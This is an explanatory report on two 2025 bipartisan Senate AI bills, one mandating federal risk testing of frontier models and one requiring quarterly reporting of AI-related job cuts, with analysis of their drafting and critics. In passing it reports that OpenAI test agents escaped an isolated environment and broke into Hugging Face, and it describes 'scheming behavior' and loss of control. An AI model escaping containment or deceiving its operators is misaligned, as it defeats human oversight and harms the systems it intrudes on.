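# The 2025 bipartisan US Senate bills on AI risk testing and AI layoffs

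## Which bills and senators are at issue, and how does a Senate bill become law?

In the autumn of 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced two bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in the US Senate, each with a different Democratic partner. On September 29, he and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a federal testing program before releasing those systems. On November 5, he and Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 3108, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which would require large employers and federal agencies to report every quarter on the jobs they had cut, added or left unfilled because of AI. This report refers to the bills as the Risk Evaluation Act and the Job Impacts Act.

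The two bills went to different committees, and Congress could pass either one without the other. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, shared the concerns behind both but made his own proposals, first in a report on AI and jobs and later in a bill to ban the most powerful systems.

The sponsors presented both bills largely as ways to gather information. "Good policy starts with good data," Warner said in his office's announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Hawley argued in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that testing would better inform Congress and the public about the risks. In the same release, Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market.

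### The four senators

Hawley was Missouri's attorney general before entering the Senate in January 2019. He sits on the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee), and he and Blumenthal both sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee. He has been hostile to the large technology companies since at least 2021, when he published a book calling them the worst threat to American liberty since the monopolies of the Gilded Age.

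His labor record is harder to interpret because it changed direction. In 2015, when Missouri Republicans failed to enact a "right-to-work" law (one that bars unions and employers from requiring workers to pay dues), Hawley tweeted that his party should stop running union-backed candidates. He told Missourinet, in *Sen. Hawley Says He No Longer Supports Right to Work* (2023), that he no longer supported right-to-work because Missouri's voters had repealed such a law. Around the same time, he visited a United Auto Workers picket line. But he still opposed the PRO Act, the main union-backed bill to make organizing easier, and told a reporter that it would hurt workers more than it helped, according to The Intercept (2023). In his op-ed *The Promise of Pro-Labor Conservatism*, Hawley emphasizes other votes, including one for more sick days for rail workers.

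Missouri union leaders were unsure how to interpret this. Jake Hummel, president of the state's AFL-CIO, suspected that Hawley was following a popular message, KCUR reported in *Missouri Republicans are reaching out to the state's trade unions* (2024). The sociologist Jake Rosenfeld told the station that Hawley and a few other Republicans had so far turned toward labor in mostly symbolic ways, but that this gave others in the party room to break with its orthodoxy. That seems a fair reading, since up to 2025 Hawley had really changed his position on one issue but still opposed the bill that unions wanted most.

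Blumenthal, a Democrat, was Connecticut's attorney general for two decades before joining the Senate in 2011. He is the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the Veterans' Affairs Committee, and he cosponsored the PRO Act. His best-known technology bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, also had a Republican partner, Marsha Blackburn. In 2023 he and Hawley led the Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee and published a framework that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to get licenses.

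Warner, also a Democrat, made his money in the mobile phone business, served as governor of Virginia and became a senator in 2009. He is the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's list of committee leaders. He too had worked with Hawley before, on a 2019 bill to make large platforms tell users what their data was worth. He was less aligned with the unions than Blumenthal was, and in 2021 was one of three Senate Democrats who had not cosponsored the PRO Act.

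Sanders caucuses with the Democrats and is the ranking member of the HELP Committee. As its chairman in 2023 and 2024, he was the lead Senate sponsor of the PRO Act and led an investigation into injuries at Amazon's warehouses. He and Hawley had already worked together in December 2020, when they tried to force a vote on $2,000 pandemic relief checks and other Republican senators blocked it.

### From introduction to signature

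A senator introduces a bill by filing its text, and the Senate gives it a number. Some members first publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment, with no formal standing. Other senators can sign on to the bill as cosponsors. A long list of cosponsors, especially from both parties, shows the leadership that a bill has support, but a cosponsor has not promised to vote for it and can withdraw.

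The Senate then refers the bill to a committee based on its subject. The Risk Evaluation Act went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee), even though the testing program would belong to the Department of Energy. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee, and neither Hawley nor Blumenthal was a member when the bill arrived. The Job Impacts Act went to the HELP Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. Hawley is a member of that committee, and Sanders leads its minority.

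Most bills stop at this stage. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing on a bill and whether to schedule a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Of the two, only the markup advances a bill. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a hearing on "rogue AI" that Hawley chaired on September 30, 2026. That hearing took place in a subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee, which was responsible for neither bill, and ended without agreement on next steps.

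The GUARD Act, another Hawley-Blumenthal bill, is an example of a successful markup. It would bar minors from using AI companion chatbots, and Warner is among its cosponsors. On April 30, 2026, the Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill's age-verification rule, raised its maximum criminal fine to $250,000 per offense and approved it 22 to 0, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). But nobody had scheduled a vote of the full Senate. In practice, the majority leader, Republican John Thune in this Congress, decides whether to schedule one.

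A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. The main exceptions are nominations and budget bills considered under a special procedure. Because of the 60-vote threshold, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, called cooperation across the parties a crucial first step for legislation. Republicans began this Congress with 53 seats, fewer than 60. Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will have 56 seats from January, so they will also need votes from the other party.

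The Senate can vote to advance a bill without passing it. On November 9, 2026, it voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill still faced amendments and a final vote.

The House of Representatives must then pass the same text. House members often introduce a companion bill so that both chambers can work at once, and if the two versions differ, the chambers have to agree on one. A bill can also pass the House first. Hawley's Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would stop employers from dragging out negotiations with new unions, did so in June 2026. Sponsors who cannot get floor time for a bill sometimes attach its language to one that Congress is almost certain to pass. In late 2026 lawmakers were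 trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Last comes the president, who can sign the bill or veto it. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, which is rare.

Each Congress lasts two years, and the current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number, loses its cosponsors and starts over in committee.

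### Frontier AI, loss of control and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, usually those trained with the most computing power. In late 2026, the term covered models that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as solving complex, multistep problems on their own and writing code for their own systems.

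Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions, or resists oversight or shutdown. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. The definition in the Risk Evaluation Act also covers much smaller failures, since it includes any case in which a system deviates from rules its operators set.

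Superintelligence is the loosest of the three terms. It roughly means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most mental tasks, but the bills define it differently. Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act applies the term only to systems that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, can match or exceed people in most domains, and could potentially modify themselves in ways that plausibly escape human control. Sanders's bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), covers any system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that could do the latter but matches people in only a few domains could therefore meet Sanders's definition but not Hawley's.

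Warnings about losing control of AI came mostly from computer scientists and people inside the AI companies, while warnings about lost jobs came more from unions and from politicians who seek union support. Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley compared the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, AP reported, and in September 2026 current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared for human survival. On jobs, Hawley told the Teamsters convention in June 2026 that "AI cheerleaders" wanted to replace every job they could with an algorithm, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

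Part of the reason is probably that each side had a different kind of evidence. Unions and statistical agencies can count layoffs as they happen, although people disagree about how much AI had to do with them. Experts who spoke to Roll Call for *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) expected AI to change tasks more than to cause mass unemployment. Before the incidents of 2026, the case for worrying about control rested mainly on laboratory tests and on forecasts about systems that did not exist yet. The remedies also belong to different professions. Testing a model for deception takes engineers with security clearances, while labor lawyers and the Labor Department already handle the usual answers to job loss, which are retraining, benefits and bargaining rights.

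At the September 2026 hearing, Hawley also expressed some distrust of AI executives. He said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence, and complained that they talked about the end of the world while avoiding blame for the damage their products did. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* also records his objection that they wanted an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. People who already think the companies are too powerful can interpret their leaders' warnings as an attempt to gain more control.

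The split was never complete, however. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the best-known people warning about catastrophic risk, said that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Hawley cited the same range, attributing it to "experts", when he and Warner announced the Job Impacts Act.

### Timeline

- July 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill on personal data and on copyrighted works that companies use to train AI.
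- September 29, 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Risk Evaluation Act.
- October 2025: Sanders publishes a report on AI and jobs.
- November 5, 2025: Hawley and Warner introduce the Job Impacts Act.
- March 2026: Warner, Hawley and seven other senators ask federal statistical agencies for better data on AI and work, in a letter that the Hampton Roads Messenger covered in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*.
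- September 3, 2026: Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas; they unveil the legislation itself on September 23.
- September 15, 2026: Axios reports that Hawley and Blumenthal have written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act.
- September 30, 2026: Hawley chairs the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of the next Congress.
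- December 2, 2026: Sanders calls AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical*.

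## What would the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act require of AI developers?

The Risk Evaluation Act has five short sections. Its central rule, a sentence in Section 4, would forbid anyone from releasing one of the largest AI systems without taking part in a federal testing program. Section 3 defines which systems and developers the rule covers, and Section 5 would create the program.

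### The computing threshold

The official text from the U.S. Congress covers any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. For language models, engineers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6.

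Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 trillion tokens. The bill would cover the model if it had more than about 417 billion parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations to train, which is just under the bill's threshold of 10^26. A model with 500 billion parameters would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold.

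Real models are harder to classify. Many large ones use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the rule of thumb counts only that fraction. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion at a time would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same data. Developers also keep training a model after the main run, for instance to improve its reasoning, and the bill has no instructions for counting this later training. If it counts, the 400-billion-parameter model above would cross the line with 5 percent more computing. That could easily happen, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the cost of later training was becoming comparable to that of the main run.

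Outsiders can only estimate many of these totals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. Anthropic knows the actual figure, but the bill doesn't separately require developers to report their totals.

The threshold would also cover more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model to exceed it. The group's median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, and it warned that a fixed threshold of 10^26 could become hard to administer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different method and had a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028.

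The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as any other law, and the bill provides no faster procedure. This keeps the department from widening its own powers, but it also means the definition would probably stay the same for years.

Meanwhile, developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computing. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5's main training run than for that of the weaker GPT-4.5, according to Transformer. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats computing thresholds as most useful for initially selecting models that need a closer look. The bill uses its threshold roughly that way, since crossing it leads to tests. But a dangerous model below the threshold would not be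 tested, and the Secretary could not add it without Congress.

### What developers would have to hand over

The bill defines a developer as any person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A firm that heavily retrained someone else's open model could therefore qualify, although the bill does not define how much modification is substantial. The definition also includes "taking steps to initiate a training run", so a company might have obligations before its model is finished.

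Developers would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the Energy Secretary the materials needed to carry it out. These may include the AI system's code, training data, weights, interface engine, and details of its training and architecture. The weights are the parameter values the system learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the system.

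The bill requires developers to provide information "on request", so a developer would have to send its model weights only if the Secretary asked for them. Hawley's office described the bill as requiring developers to submit product information before deployment, but the text contains no standard filing that every developer must make. The text also does not define "participate". Participation is mandatory, but the program must "offer" testing, so participating presumably means accepting the tests offered. The department would have to settle that in practice.

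### A ban that depends on taking part

Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy a covered system unless they comply with Section 4(a), which contains only the two duties just described, to participate and to supply materials, and sets no safety standard. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them, but the bill doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations. Even if the testers found that a model deceived its operators and helped with cyberattacks, the developer could still release it.

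The bill's text requires the developer, rather than the product, to comply, but press coverage often described a stricter bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) refers to approval in its headline, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said that developers would submit their models for "testing and approval". According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, a system would stay off the market until the developer showed that the product complied.

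The bill gives the government no formal veto over AI models, but the worry that it could work like one has some basis. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reported. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish testing a model and no limit on how often it can ask for more material. If participating means completing the tests, a slow or hostile department could hold up a release without ever rejecting it.

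A year later, senators were discussing a power to block AI models. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks about letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products, and about involving federal courts when the government wanted to stop a release. The Risk Evaluation Act doesn't include that blocking power or a role for the courts. It also leaves state AI laws in place, while the measure under discussion in 2026 would have stopped states from enforcing some of them.

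### What counts as deployment

To deploy a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer". This covers free chatbots and previews for a few selected customers. The definition explicitly includes open-source release, in which a developer publishes a model for others to download. Checking a model before open-source release is sensible because nobody can recall it once other people have copies.

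The definition leaves out a company's internal use of a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, commented favorably on the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but criticized it for requiring no disclosure before training begins or before internal use. The criticism is mostly right. The Secretary could probably ask about an unreleased model, because the duties in Section 4(a) apply to developers whether or not they have deployed anything. But the developer would not have to disclose the model without being asked, and the ban would not stop the developer from using it internally.

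The deployment ban would not have applied to OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because they were under internal testing. Blumenthal nonetheless cited the incident as a reason to pass the bill. In the letter published in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026), he objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms of an outside audit and limited it to data from one week. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts that the agents had apparently left on an abandoned German website. He argued that this showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", such as the bill would require.

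The bill would have helped less than Blumenthal suggested. It would have given the Energy Department grounds to demand records from OpenAI, with a fine for refusing. But outside assessments would take place only "to the extent feasible", and they would be classified. Developers would not have to report incidents when they happened. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that had welcomed the bill, came closer to what Blumenthal described by asking the Senate to require independent audits of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

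### The fine

Anyone who broke either rule would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum and does not specify who would decide the amount or how a company could appeal.

At its minimum rate, the fine seems unlikely to hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it as high enough to do so. A full year of violations at that rate would cost $365 million, while Epoch AI estimated that the computing clusters already under construction in 2025 would cost around $10 billion each. A leading company could treat the minimum fine as a launch expense. The same fine could bankrupt a university group or a small company that had modified an open model.

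### The Energy Department's program

The department would have 90 days from enactment to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The bill gives no separate start date for the ban, so read literally, the ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, up to three months before developers had a program to join.

The program's main job would be to collect data on how likely a given system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Besides loss of control, the term covers:

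- the risk that an adversary of the United States turns the system into a weapon;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the people in charge, for instance by hiding what the system can do;
- damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets.

Some of the testing would be classified. The department would use red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that they expect in the real world.

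Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. If the program started on its last permitted day, that would leave 270 days to test models and draw conclusions. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also propose automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight or approach superintelligence. The Secretary would update it at least once a year.

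The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The duty to participate has no separate expiry date, but it would have no effect once the program ended.

The bill is mainly meant to gather information, with a ban to make developers cooperate. Its weakness is that it concentrates on the period before release. Biometric Update reported that Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called testing before deployment important but insufficient, and urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harms that emerge later. Annual updates to Congress would cover only part of that gap.

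### Labor markets as a safety risk

When he introduced the bill, Hawley warned against putting AI ahead of "labor protections", and Blumenthal promised scrutiny of threats to labor markets. Supporters outside Congress also raised labor concerns. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, quoted Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, on the need to safeguard national security, families and "our workforce". But the bill contains no protections for workers. It refers to labor in only a few phrases, most importantly in its definition of an adverse AI incident, which includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

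Serious harm to workers would probably qualify by itself, but the wording leaves this unclear. The phrase joins civil liberties, competition and the labor market with "and", where "or" would have been clearer, so a strict reader could conclude that all three must erode together. The same definition uses "or" elsewhere for alternatives, which supports the strict reading. But under that reading, an AI system that destroyed civil liberties would not count unless it also damaged competition and the labor market, which would be a strange result. The bill's opening section also lists labor markets as one of several separate risks, and the sponsors talked about them that way.

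The bill does not define a healthy labor market either. Mass layoffs would seem to damage one, but so might falling wages or a collapse in entry-level hiring. The bill's instructions for the 360-day plan mention threats to "economic competition (including in labor markets)", which could also refer to a few employers gaining too much power over pay. The word "incident" is an awkward fit for any of these harms, because a labor market changes across many employers over many months, rather than in a single event like a model breaking into a computer network.

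That makes labor harm difficult to test for. The Energy Department could give a model tasks from accounting or customer service and measure how many it completed as well as a trained worker. The results would show which jobs the model might affect, but not how many people would lose them. That depends on the model's price, what employers do with the time they save, and whether lower costs bring in more business, and none of this has happened before a model is released. The department could combine its test results with economic forecasts, but the forecasts would be far less certain than a finding that a model can get past a particular safeguard.

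Other agencies collect the data on what happens to workers. In March 2026, Hawley and Warner led a group of senators in asking the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau for better figures. According to the Hampton Roads Messenger, their requests included adding AI questions to the monthly household survey and asking employers how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to their use of AI. The Risk Evaluation Act gives none of these agencies a role, though the Energy Secretary could choose to consult them.

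The most likely explanation is that the sponsors designed the program around classified tests of dangerous capabilities, in which the Labor Department has no particular expertise. Five weeks later, Hawley introduced a separate bill on layoffs that does rely on the Labor Department. The labor clause would have little direct effect on developers. It gives the Energy Department another subject to study and report on, but a finding that a model threatened millions of jobs would not delay its release, because a bad test result doesn't block release.

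### From the 2023 framework to the 2025 bill

On September 8, 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal announced the much broader framework mentioned above, a short list of principles for future legislation. In the version from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with a new independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit them, and people harmed by AI could sue.

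The framework's oversight body would also "monitor and report on" the economic effects of AI, "such as effects on employment". This is a clearer assignment than the one in the 2025 bill, because the body would track employment over time rather than have to predict it from tests of a single model.

*Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, called the framework the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The Risk Evaluation Act came two years later and adopted only part of the framework. It kept pre-deployment testing but dropped the license, the independent body and the incident reports, although licensing could return as a recommendation in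 the 360-day plan. Hawley put the right to sue into another bill, the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced the same week with Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin.

The bill also covers far fewer models than the framework would have. The framework's example of a model that should need a license was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took around 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half of the 2025 threshold. But only the bill mentions superintelligence and nationalization. The senators had moved from licensing a product already on the market to studying a possible future danger, and they now wanted evidence before choosing the rules.

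### Objections to the design

The clause on nationalization attracted the most attention. The program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". *Reason* called this part of the bill ominous. Marsha Blackburn reused the Energy Department program in a draft bill, and Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, attacked the nationalization idea there too. Its paper *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) counted the idea among the provisions that would undermine American technological leadership.

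Supporters answer that a government facing superintelligence should have considered every option beforehand. MIRI's commentary praised the clause as a sign that the sponsors took the subject seriously. The text supports the milder interpretation, since it calls for proposals and the department could not seize anything unless Congress passed another law. Investors might still dislike a federal agency drawing up such plans, but this concern is speculative, and the clause applies only if superintelligence looks likely.

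The objection about model weights is stronger. Weights can represent billions of dollars of research in a file small enough to carry on a thumb drive, and the Foundation for American Innovation argued that giving the government a copy creates another place to steal them from. The think tank counted 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. Coyle (2025) added in *S 2938 Introduced* that the bill does not limit how the department may share what it receives, including under the Freedom of Information Act. That law already exempts trade secrets and classified records, so disclosure is a smaller worry than theft.

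Supporters see access as the purpose of the bill. MIRI's commentary argued that officials need to know what companies are building in order to respond in time, and testers who depend on the developer for access can examine only what it chooses to show them. As a compromise, the department could test a model on the developer's own secure computers without taking the weights away, which nothing in the text prevents. The ATOMIC Act, a later House bill from Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, comes closer to requiring this. It would create a similar seven-year program for nuclear risks alone. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, developers would provide "secure access" for the tests, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. Similar language would improve the Risk Evaluation Act without much weakening its purpose.

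Another problem is that the bill provides no funding. An earlier proposal, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, combined risk evaluation with a wider research program and allotted $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Supporters of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill can point out that Congress often creates a program in one law and funds it in another. The department also has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience with classified research. In 2026, it and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened a platform for testing AI models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. But that platform is for utilities, grid operators and others in the energy sector to check the models they use. Classified testing of every frontier model would be a much larger job, and 90 days is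 very little time to hire for it without a budget.

The Commerce Department already tests frontier models, with developers who volunteer, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The Foundation for American Innovation called CAISI a far more natural home for this work and saw no reason to duplicate it at the Energy Department. It argued that the creation of CAISI had settled the question of compulsory testing in favor of voluntary cooperation. A rival bipartisan bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would build on that arrangement. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*, the bill would authorize CAISI to write voluntary standards, with testing facilities that draw on the Energy Department's laboratories.

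The sponsors reply that a company can stop voluntary testing wherever it wants. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026, in a letter reported by Solender, three months after President Trump ordered a voluntary federal testing scheme. OpenAI's limits on its outside auditors, as Blumenthal described them, are good evidence for the sponsors' view and for making the tests compulsory, but Congress could do that at CAISI as easily as at the Energy Department. The case for the Energy Department is narrower and depends mostly on its expertise in nuclear weapons and other classified subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported both bills, so at least one of the Risk Evaluation Act's backers did not think Congress had to choose between the two agencies.

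## What would the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act require of employers?

The Job Impacts Act would require employers to count AI's effects on workers after they occur and report the numbers to the Labor Department every quarter. The Risk Evaluation Act would require the Energy Department to estimate a model's effects on workers before the public uses it. The Job Impacts Act has only one substantive section, and it would not stop employers from replacing workers with AI.

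### Who would report

Under the bill's official text, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to report as soon as it became law. Private companies would have to report only if the Labor Secretary extended the requirement to them by regulation. The Secretary would have 180 days to write that regulation, and would first have to consult the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Treasury and take public comments.

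The regulation would apply to private companies with a large workforce, a high value or a big effect on regional or national employment. The Secretary would consider thresholds for headcount, revenue or industry when deciding which companies to include. The requirements would have to be proportionate to a company's size, and the Secretary would have to create procedures for confidential data.

A listed biotechnology company with 20 employees would have to report immediately, with no allowance for its size, while a private company with 100,000 employees would not have to report until the regulation was in place. Listed companies might get very little warning, because the bill has no start date. If the president signed it on March 20, their first reports would be due by April 30, probably before the Labor Department had a form ready.

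Some employers would not have to report. The bill defines a private company as a "business entity engaged in interstate commerce", which excludes state and local governments and probably most nonprofit hospitals and universities. Companies that have no listed shares but file reports with the SEC, such as those that have sold bonds to the public, appear to fit neither this definition nor the one for publicly traded companies.

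### The four counts

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to report four numbers for its US workforce:

- the people it laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work;
- the people it hired because it had adopted AI;
- the positions it decided not to fill because AI had replaced or automated the work;
- the people it was retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI.

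Each reported layoff, hire, vacancy or retraining must be "substantially due" to AI. The employer would also attach codes from the North American Industry Classification System, which the government uses to classify businesses by industry. The codes don't identify occupations, so a teller, a lawyer and a programmer at the same bank could all appear under commercial banking.

The four counts would show how many jobs and workers were affected, but not which ones. That is a serious limitation, because Sen. Mark Warner promised a clear picture of "what jobs are being eliminated, which workers are being retrained" when his office announced the bill. The Labor Secretary could fix this, since the bill allows the Labor Department to require "any other information" on AI's effects on jobs. Much of the bill's value would therefore depend on how the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the part of the department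 that would run the program, used that power.

The Secretary could also add the questions to an existing Labor Department or Census Bureau survey and let employers comply by answering it instead of filing separately. But government surveys usually go to a sample of employers, and the bill requires a disclosure from every covered one, so the agencies would have to send the survey to many more companies. Later bills proposed other ways of collecting the data.

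The Bureau would publish a summary within 60 days of the end of each quarter and send it to Congress. The fourth-quarter summary would include annual totals. Every second quarter, the Bureau would also analyze the net impact over the past six months, using whatever other data it had.

It would also have to publish "the data underlying such reports." This could mean each listed company's own figures, because the bill's confidentiality procedures apply only to private companies, or it could mean totals by industry. The text is unclear about which, and the choice would probably affect how candid companies were.

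### A worked example

Suppose that a listed bank reports these figures for the quarter ending March 31:

| Effect of AI on the bank's US workforce | Number |
|---|---|
| People laid off | 120 |
| Vacated posts left unfilled | 80 |
| People hired | 15 |
| People in retraining | 300 |

The bank would have to send its report by April 30, and the Bureau would publish its summary by May 30. (Read literally, the bill has the Bureau summarize disclosures that employers submit "during the quarter". The bank submits its report in April, so its numbers would appear only in the summary due on August 29. The sponsors almost certainly meant May 30.)

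The bill gives no formula for the net impact. The simplest one subtracts layoffs from hires:

15 − 120 = −105

If the Bureau also subtracted the posts that the bank left unfilled, the result would be:

15 − 120 − 80 = −185

Both are reasonable. The first shows how many more people the bank dismissed than hired because of AI, and the second comes closer to the number of jobs that disappeared. The 300 people in retraining are the largest group in the table, but they do not affect either result.

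A net figure also doesn't show how many people were laid off or hired. The bank's figure would still be −105 if it had laid off 1,000 people and hired 895. The 15 new employees might be engineers in another city who earn three times as much as the people who left. Since the bank would not have to report its total headcount, readers could not tell from the disclosure whether 105 jobs were a tenth of its workforce or a tiny fraction. They also would not learn whether the 300 retrained employees kept their jobs.

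Two drafting problems could further distort the totals. A bank that lays people off because of AI has usually also decided not to fill their positions, and the bill does not exclude those positions from the third count. One bank might leave them out and report 80 unfilled positions, while another in the same situation might include them and report 200. The fourth count covers everyone the employer "is retraining", including people who started in an earlier quarter. If the 300 employees were on a year-long course, the bank would report them four times, and adding up the quarters would give an annual total of 1,200. Clear instructions on the reporting form could prevent both errors.

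### What does "substantially due" mean?

Instructions would also have to explain "substantially due," the bill's main test, which the bill doesn't define. Suppose that 40 of the 120 people the bank laid off had processed documents that software now reads without help. The other 80 had worked in mortgage lending, where high interest rates had cut business by a third and AI had taken over some of the paperwork. If "substantially due" means that AI was the main reason, the bank might report 40 layoffs. If AI only has to be one important reason, it would report all 120. For the same layoffs, the simpler net figure would be −25 in the first case and −105 in the second.

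The bill's grammar makes this worse. It refers to the number of laid-off individuals "that are substantially due to" automation, so the phrase describes the people rather than the layoffs. The employment law firm Jackson Lewis misread the first count as whether the number of people laid off "has substantially increased" because of AI, and many personnel departments could misread it too.

The bill's definition of AI is also a problem because it could include fraud-detection software that banks were using long before chatbots. The definition comes from a 2020 law and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to achieve goals people set.

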